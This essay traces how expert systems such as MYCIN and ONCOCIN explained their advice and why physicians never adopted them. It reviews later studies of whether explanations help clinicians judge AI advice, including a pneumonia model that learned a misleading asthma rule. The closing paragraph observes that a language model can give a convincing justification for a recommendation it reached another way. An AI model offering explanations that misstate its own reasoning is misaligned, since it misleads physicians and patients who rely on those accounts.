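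The treatment that patients had received did nearly as well as MYCIN's, partly because the physicians at the county hospital gave more drugs. They prescribed two or three antimicrobials in eight of the ten cases, and in six of those one or none would have been enough. MYCIN was more selective, which reduces side effects but also lost it some approval. In a case of meningococcal meningitis, it prescribed penicillin alone, as did four of the specialists. The other four wanted a second drug until the laboratory had identified the organism, and rated MYCIN's choice unacceptable.

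Specialists often disagreed like this. Two specialists judging the same prescription differed on whether it was acceptable about four times in ten. In a later analysis, Reed Letsinger, a graduate student in the group, scored the specialists' own prescriptions against one another's judgments. The specialists averaged about 70 percent, and half of them scored higher than MYCIN. They may have had an advantage, because they could have looked at the ten prescriptions before writing their own.

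The trial suggests that MYCIN's advice on meningitis was about as good as that of Stanford's specialists. MYCIN beat the best faculty member by only two ratings out of 80, and ten cases are too few to rank them. The cases were also not a random sample, although *Major Lessons from This Work* describes them as one. The specialists who judged the prescriptions saw none of MYCIN's explanations, so the trial could not show whether explanations helped anyone judge the advice. Yu and colleagues left it to later studies in a clinical setting to find out whether physicians would accept the program.

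### Why physicians never used MYCIN

Those studies never took place. The group had planned to test MYCIN on hospital wards, but it stopped work on the program in 1978 and kept it only for demonstrations and student projects. Some of the reasons had little to do with users. Two of the infectious disease specialists were leaving Stanford, money for extending the medical knowledge was hard to find, and the researchers wanted to try new designs elsewhere. Buchanan and Shortliffe say in *Human Engineering of Medical Expert Systems* that they could have gone ahead anyway, since the program worked and a clinical test would have taken little extra effort. They decided against it because they "knew the program was likely to be unacceptable", for mundane reasons.

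One obstacle to MYCIN's use was that physicians didn't feel they needed it. Studies had found many antibiotic prescriptions to be irrational, but most physicians seemed satisfied with the way they chose the drugs. Another obstacle was that using MYCIN took more work than telephoning a specialist. A physician would have had to find a free terminal, log on, and type answers to the usual 50 or 60 questions, many of them about laboratory results that were already on other computers at Stanford. MYCIN ran on a shared research machine, and when that was busy, pauses between questions could make a consultation last 30 minutes or even an hour.

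Part of the trouble came from backward chaining, which made MYCIN's questions easy to explain but also gave the program control over what to ask and when. A physician who already knew the crucial fact had to wait until MYCIN asked about it. The group had chosen this method largely to avoid having the program interpret a physician's free description of a patient. Alain Bonnet, a visiting researcher from France, tried to let physicians volunteer information at the start of a session, but his program, BAOBAB, never worked well enough to become part of MYCIN.

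Physicians had given little hint of these problems in the survey. They ranked "little effort to learn or use" ninth among their demands and voice commands instead of typing tenth. People asked about an imaginary program may not picture themselves typing 50 answers while a patient waits. The physicians' second-highest demand, however, was availability at any time and place, and MYCIN would have done badly on that.

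In *Major Lessons from This Work*, Buchanan and Shortliffe admit that they had believed in a "better mousetrap" theory, that the world would adopt a program if it solved an important problem well. They had looked for a medical task that physicians performed badly, documented the need, and built a program that performed it well. They write, "In retrospect, that was naive." Shortliffe made the same point in the title of a 1982 editorial, *Good Advice is Not Enough*. Other programs had the same difficulty as MYCIN. In *Decision Support in Medicine*, Wendt, Knaup-Gregori and Winter (2000) wrote that clinical decision-support programs were still not in widespread use after several decades of research.

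MYCIN is therefore a poor test of whether explanation persuades physicians to use a program. Its developers thought that good advice and explanations would not make up for an hour at a terminal. They were probably right, but no group of practicing physicians had the chance to test their forecast.

### ONCOCIN in the clinic

The group chose its next medical problem with these obstacles in mind. The resulting system, ONCOCIN, advised on chemotherapy for cancer patients enrolled in clinical trials. Shortliffe, Scott and colleagues explain in *An Expert System for Oncology Protocol Management* (1981) that each trial had a written plan, often 40 to 60 pages long, and that a large cancer center might run 30 to 60 trials at once. No physician could remember all the details, but in a busy clinic many relied on memory anyway, so some patients got too much or too little of a drug. The need was easier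 to recognize than it had been with antibiotics, and most of the knowledge was already written down.

ONCOCIN had been in limited use at Stanford's oncology clinic since May 1981. Physicians already filled in a paper form at each visit, recording test results and drug doses. ONCOCIN put the form on a screen and let them complete it in any order, using a keypad with 21 keys. They could leave any item blank except three that were essential for choosing treatment. While they entered data, a separate part of the program worked out the treatment, so the recommendation was usually ready when they finished. Each session at the terminal took 5 to 7 minutes and replaced the paperwork. Physicians needed about 30 minutes of training.

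Explanation became less prominent, but one area of the screen still showed a brief justification for whichever recommended dose the physician was pointing at, without the physician having to type WHY. The project's first stated aim was to show that a consultation program with explanations could gain acceptance in a busy clinic.

Physicians soon complained, mostly about interruptions and extra work. None of the complaints that Buchanan and Shortliffe list was about the explanations. The program would stop physicians in the middle of the form to ask a special question, so the developers moved such questions to a later section and made them optional. It also asked physicians to justify any change to a recommended dose, even if they had only rounded it to suit the size of a pill, so the developers had it ignore small changes. A printer immediately made the program more attractive by producing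 the visit notes that physicians would otherwise have had to dictate.

This might mean that the explanations were good, or that busy physicians hardly looked at them. The clinic's experience cannot show which is true, because the group had changed nearly everything at once, including the medical problem, the keyboard, the speed and the control physicians had over the session. A data manager was also on hand to help whenever ONCOCIN was running, and the oncologists had helped design it. Any of these could account for its limited success.

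In *Human Engineering of Medical Expert Systems*, Buchanan and Shortliffe concede that they "could not prove that explanations would make a difference" without controlled studies in a clinic. In *The Problem of Evaluation* they suggest comparing two versions of a program that differ only in the feature of interest. William Clancey and Greg Cooper, another member of the group, had done something close to this with MYCIN's certainty factors. They made the numbers coarser, reran the meningitis cases, and found that the program's decisions hardly changed. Nobody in the group ran the same kind of comparison for explanation by giving some physicians MYCIN with WHY and HOW and others MYCIN without them.

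## Does later evidence support Buchanan's argument, and does it apply to modern AI?

Buchanan kept working on explanation after MYCIN, but he next built explanations for patients. *An intelligent interactive system for delivering individualized information to patients* (Buchanan, Moore and colleagues, 1995) describes a program that he and his colleagues built at the University of Pittsburgh for people with migraine. The program questioned patients before they saw a neurologist and gave the neurologist a summary of the answers. After the visit, it explained the diagnosis and the prescription to the patient.

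### Explaining migraine to patients

This time the researchers studied their users first. They spent 70 hours watching neurologists and other staff with patients, and interviewed 12 people with migraine. Neurologists had told them that patients would mostly need textbook information about how migraine works and what side effects the drugs have, but patients cared least about how migraine and its drugs work. They most wanted to know whether they had something like a brain tumor or a stroke. They often kept this fear from their doctors, so the team had the program address it for everyone.

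Buchanan and colleagues write that designers of medical programs often rely on their own assumptions about what users need to know, and that this may be one reason users don't accept the programs. The MYCIN group had relied on such an assumption for most of a decade. *Educating Migraine Patients Through On-Line Generation of Medical Explanations* describes the problems of using this technology in a clinic as linguistic, psychological and socio-cultural rather than technological.

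The migraine program was also better at conversation than MYCIN, which had treated each question separately. The newer program planned every answer around a goal and recorded which goals it had met and how. One goal was to ease the fear that migraine lasts forever. The program might first tell a woman that migraine often improves after menopause. If she then asked whether her headaches would ever stop, it referred back to that answer and added that attacks often become less frequent with age in both men and women.

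Sixteen people with headaches tried the program. All liked it and 15 said they had learned something, but only nine thought the information would help them manage their headaches better. Half found something in it confusing or inappropriate. The researchers did not measure whether anyone's health improved.

The program in this project explained a diagnosis that a physician had made and typed in. "Explanation" had previously meant a program's account of its own reasoning. One of the program's goals was to make the patient believe the diagnosis, so it described the typical signs of migraine, pointed out the ones the patient had reported, and mentioned that migraine often runs in families. It had no step for symptoms that pointed to something else, so it did little to help the patient judge whether the diagnosis was right. This is a sensible way to reassure someone whose neurologist is right,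 but it would probably reassure a misdiagnosed patient too.

### Do explanations make people accept advice?

Ye and Johnson (1995), in *The Impact of Explanation Facilities on User Acceptance of Expert Systems Advice*, noted that there was little evidence on this question, even though people considered explanation one of the most important abilities of an expert system. They had 20 practicing auditors evaluate the output of a simulated expert system for auditing, which offered three types of explanation:

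- A **trace** shows the steps the program took, as MYCIN's WHY and HOW did.
- A **justification** gives the reason a step is sound, which is close to what Clancey called support knowledge.
- A **strategy** explanation describes the overall plan for solving the problem.

Explanations made the advice more acceptable to the auditors, and justifications changed their attitudes the most. This supports Buchanan's claim about acceptance, but it also suggests that MYCIN mainly offered a less persuasive type of explanation. The sample was small, and the auditors were in a laboratory with no client depending on them. Ye and Johnson expected similar results in other fields where decisions depend on judgment, have serious consequences and are hard to check, as is often the case in medicine. But when a decision is hard to check, it is also hard to know whether an explanation has persuaded people of something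 true.

Evidence from clinicians is similar. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, rated only eight studies, about one in six, as having a low risk of bias. One of the eight surveyed 97 clinicians about a method that highlights the parts of an image that most influenced a neural network. The clinicians rated its explanations as easy to understand and trustworthy. Like the Stanford survey of 1980, this study recorded opinions and did not observe what clinicians did with the advice.

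Explanation may matter less than a model's clinical performance and the attitudes people start with. *Assessing the communication gap between AI models and healthcare professionals* tested a predictive model with clinicians on invented cases. It concluded that successful use depended partly on how the software presented explanations, but more on these other two factors.

Physicians also use some systems whose reasoning they cannot follow. Undark's *Unpacking the Black Box in Artificial Intelligence for Medicine* describes a neural network at Massachusetts General Hospital that helps detect dense breast tissue, a risk factor for cancer, in mammograms. Buchanan and Shortliffe's working assumption that physicians would not seek advice from a source they could not examine was therefore too strong. It may hold better for advice like MYCIN's, because a physician who was unsure which drug to prescribe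 had no quick way to check that advice, whereas a radiologist can look at the same mammogram and see whether the tissue is dense.

### Do explanations help people catch bad advice?

An experiment can test people's judgment only if some of the advice they receive is wrong. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* found that explanations improved accuracy, but all the advice was correct. Participants could have scored perfectly by following every recommendation, so the result doesn't show whether the explanations helped them judge the advice or only made them more likely to follow it.

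Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, came much closer to the experiment the MYCIN group never ran. They recruited 457 physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants at hospitals in 13 US states. The Hospitalist reports that each was asked to diagnose nine written cases of acute respiratory failure. The possible causes were pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, a long-term lung condition. Some cases came with predictions from a standard AI model and others with predictions from a systematically biased one. The researchers randomly assigned 226 of the clinicians to see image-based explanations with the predictions and the other 231 to see the predictions alone.

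When clinicians saw the standard model's predictions with explanations, their accuracy rose 4.4 percentage points above their baseline. The biased model's predictions lowered accuracy by 11.3 points, and adding explanations did not reduce this harm. This is strong evidence against the idea that any explanation will help a clinician notice a bad recommendation.

The study is weaker evidence against Buchanan's own claim, because its explanations were very different from MYCIN's. Highlighting part of an X-ray shows where the evidence came from but not how the model got from there to a diagnosis. MYCIN printed both the evidence and the conclusion, and a clinician might have objected to a biased rule written in English. Sarah Jabbour, the study's first author, also thought the tools were part of the problem. In Michigan Medicine's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*,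 she says researchers still have a lot of work to do on explanations that clinicians can understand.

Explanations may add little even when the advice is mostly good. In another of the stronger studies in the imaging review, 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5 percent of the time on their own, 87.7 percent with an AI prediction, and 88.5 percent when they also saw highlighting of what had influenced the prediction. The last increase was not statistically significant. If every surgeon read every scan, it amounts to about seven more correct readings out of 875. The surgeons always saw the explanation last, after the prediction had helped them correct some of their mistakes, so there were fewer left for the explanation to help with.

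### The asthma rule

The best evidence for Buchanan's claim about judgment comes from a project he worked on. In the 1990s, researchers in Pittsburgh tried to predict which patients with pneumonia were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit them and treat low-risk patients at home. *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality* (Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues, 1997) compared eight ways of learning these predictions from hospital records. Gregory Cooper had also worked on MYCIN, and Buchanan was one of his 14 coauthors.

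One of the eight methods was a neural network. Another was a program that learned IF-THEN rules from the data, so nobody had to collect them from experts. Buchanan had long been interested in this kind of learning. In the podcast series *Machine Learning*, Mitchell credits him with a 1970s program that was the first to discover new symbolic knowledge publishable in a scientific journal.

Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015) report in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* that the rule learner produced a rule linking a history of asthma to a *lower* risk of dying from pneumonia. The pattern in the records was real because hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. Without that care, their risk would have been much higher. A program that used the rule to decide who could stay at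 home would have turned away people who urgently needed treatment.

The researchers assumed that the neural network had learned the same pattern, but they could not see it by inspecting the network. They knew several ways to correct the network's predictions for patients with asthma, but they were more worried about similar patterns that nobody had noticed, perhaps one involving pregnant women. They decided the network was too risky to use on patients and chose logistic regression, a simpler method that gives each factor a weight. The regression model had also learned that asthma lowered the risk, but they could fix this by changing the weight for asthma.

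Testing the models on more hospital records would not have revealed the problem. Asthma patients in the test data had also received intensive care, so a model that rated them as low-risk would have looked more accurate. Cooper and colleagues had stated the plan's underlying assumption that a patient with a very low chance of dying in the hospital would also have a very low chance of dying at home. This was false for patients with asthma. The rule did not include the reason behind it, just as MYCIN's rules mostly left out their support knowledge, but people who knew some medicine could see that something was wrong.

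Gorry had hoped explanation would work this way, with experts reading a program's knowledge and correcting it. Buchanan's argument from responsibility concerns a different situation, in which a physician has to judge advice about one patient. The Pittsburgh researchers were looking for faults in the whole model before anyone used it. A clinician with a few minutes per case may not notice as much.

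How much accuracy they gave up depends on the data. Caruana and colleagues measured accuracy as the chance that a model ranks a patient who died as riskier than one who survived. On one set of records, the network scored 0.86 and logistic regression 0.77. On the 14,199 cases used in the 1997 study, the difference was about 0.02. The error rates of all eight methods in that study were within one percentage point of each other. Cooper's team estimated that showing a reliable difference between logistic regression and any one of the others would take about 450,000 cases on average.

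Buchanan did not reject neural networks because of this episode. He also coauthored *Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia* (Cooper, Abraham and colleagues, 2005), which found that a neural network scored best of the models tested, although five others were not significantly worse. The paper estimated that following the network's recommendations could save about $1.5 billion a year in US hospital costs. The estimate again assumed that low-risk patients treated in the hospital would have done equally well at home, and the researchers called for experiments to check the overall effect.

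Caruana's group later returned to the 14,199 cases with a model that people could read. It calculates a patient's risk as a sum:

g(E[y]) = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

Here E[y] is the probability of death, g converts it to a score, and β₀ is a starting value. Each fⱼ is the contribution of one factor, such as age, and a physician can view it as a graph. The last sum covers ten pairs of factors whose effects depend on each other. This model scored 0.857, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression and 0.846 and 0.849 for two methods that are much harder to read. It also learned the asthma pattern and rated patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain as lower-risk, possibly for the same reason. An expert can delete any of these terms or redraw its graph.

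### Explanation or validation?

Some researchers conclude that hospitals should not use opaque models for serious decisions. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that developers should build models that people can understand from the start, because trying to explain opaque ones is likely to perpetuate bad practices and could cause great harm. Her position is close to Buchanan's definition of an expert system, which excluded statistical programs that were accurate but offered little insight. The pneumonia results support her to some extent, because the readable model was also the most accurate of those compared. But the pneumonia records had only 46 factors, which medical experts had already selected. It is much harder to build a readable model that works directly from the pixels of an X-ray.

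The alternative is to treat an AI model like a drug and ask how well it works. *From Algorithm to Bedside*, a guide for clinicians, lists seven questions to ask before trusting a tool, including whether researchers studied similar patients, what they compared the tool with, and what happens when it is wrong. None is about how the model reaches its output. The guide also says that the vendor, the hospital or the clinician might be accountable when the tool fails, whereas Buchanan's argument assumed that the user was responsible. If a hospital tests a tool and accepts responsibility for it, the individual physician has less need to understand its reasoning, though someone at the hospital still has to decide whether the tests were good enough.

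The asthma rule shows that the type of test matters. Accuracy on old records would have been misleading, but Cooper and colleagues also proposed a better test, a trial that would give randomly chosen clinicians access to the model and compare their patients' outcomes with those of other clinicians' patients. Such a trial could have exposed the asthma problem if it included enough patients with asthma, but some of them might have been harmed first. Reading the rule exposed the problem before the model affected anyone's care. But reading a model cannot show whether clinicians who use it make better decisions, as the experiment by Jabbour and colleagues demonstrates. Developers of a readable model should therefore have experts inspect it and then run a trial.

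### Why a neural network cannot answer WHY

Unlike MYCIN, even a small neural network has no rules to print. The network in the 1997 pneumonia study had about 600 adjustable numbers, called weights, which is not many more than the number of rules in MYCIN. But each of MYCIN's rules meant something by itself. In the network, the entry for asthma fed into eight intermediate units, each of which combined it with 62 other inputs before passing on a result, so no single weight represented the belief that asthma lowers risk. The researchers could have changed the entry from "no" to "yes" and seen how the prediction changed, but they would have had to suspect asthma first.

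The two kinds of system also get their knowledge in different ways. Ed Feigenbaum, who had worked with Buchanan on DENDRAL, describes the difference in the Computer History Museum's *AI* (2018), a transcript of a meeting of expert-systems pioneers. He recalls that his group wanted a "gold bar" from a doctor, with the expertise and rules of good judgment packaged together. Neural networks learn from "gold dust", huge numbers of labeled examples. Peter Friedland, another participant, pointed out that an early program for lung disease had needed only about 215 cases because a doctor had explained the diagnosis in each one. A network that learned to recognize skin cancer was given only labeled pictures, without the reasons for the diagnoses.

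Researchers in explainable AI try to reconstruct the reasons for a network's output after the fact. One common method is to build a second, simpler model that imitates the network and explain that instead. Unlike a rule printed by MYCIN, the second model is only an approximation. Developers could use it in place of the network if the two always matched, but if they sometimes differ, some of its explanations are wrong, and a physician may not be able to tell which. Interpretability researchers study the network itself to work out what its internal parts represent. This is closer to what MYCIN did, but the parts need not correspond to anything a physician would recognize as a rule.

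Researchers who study explanation in decision-support software often trace their field back to MYCIN. In modern work on readable models, Caruana and colleagues cite a 1995 paper on rule learning that Buchanan coauthored. Methods for explaining neural networks share MYCIN's aim but have little technically in common with its WHY and HOW commands.

Language models, the networks behind today's chatbots, can answer "why" and follow-up questions in fluent English. They can also supply the medical causes that MYCIN's rules left out, such as the effect of tetracycline on teeth. But a language model generates an explanation the same way it generates any other text, and nothing in that process guarantees that the explanation describes how the model reached its recommendation. Unlike MYCIN, a language model can produce an excellent justification for a recommendation it reached another way, and a physician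 who checks the justification may find nothing wrong.
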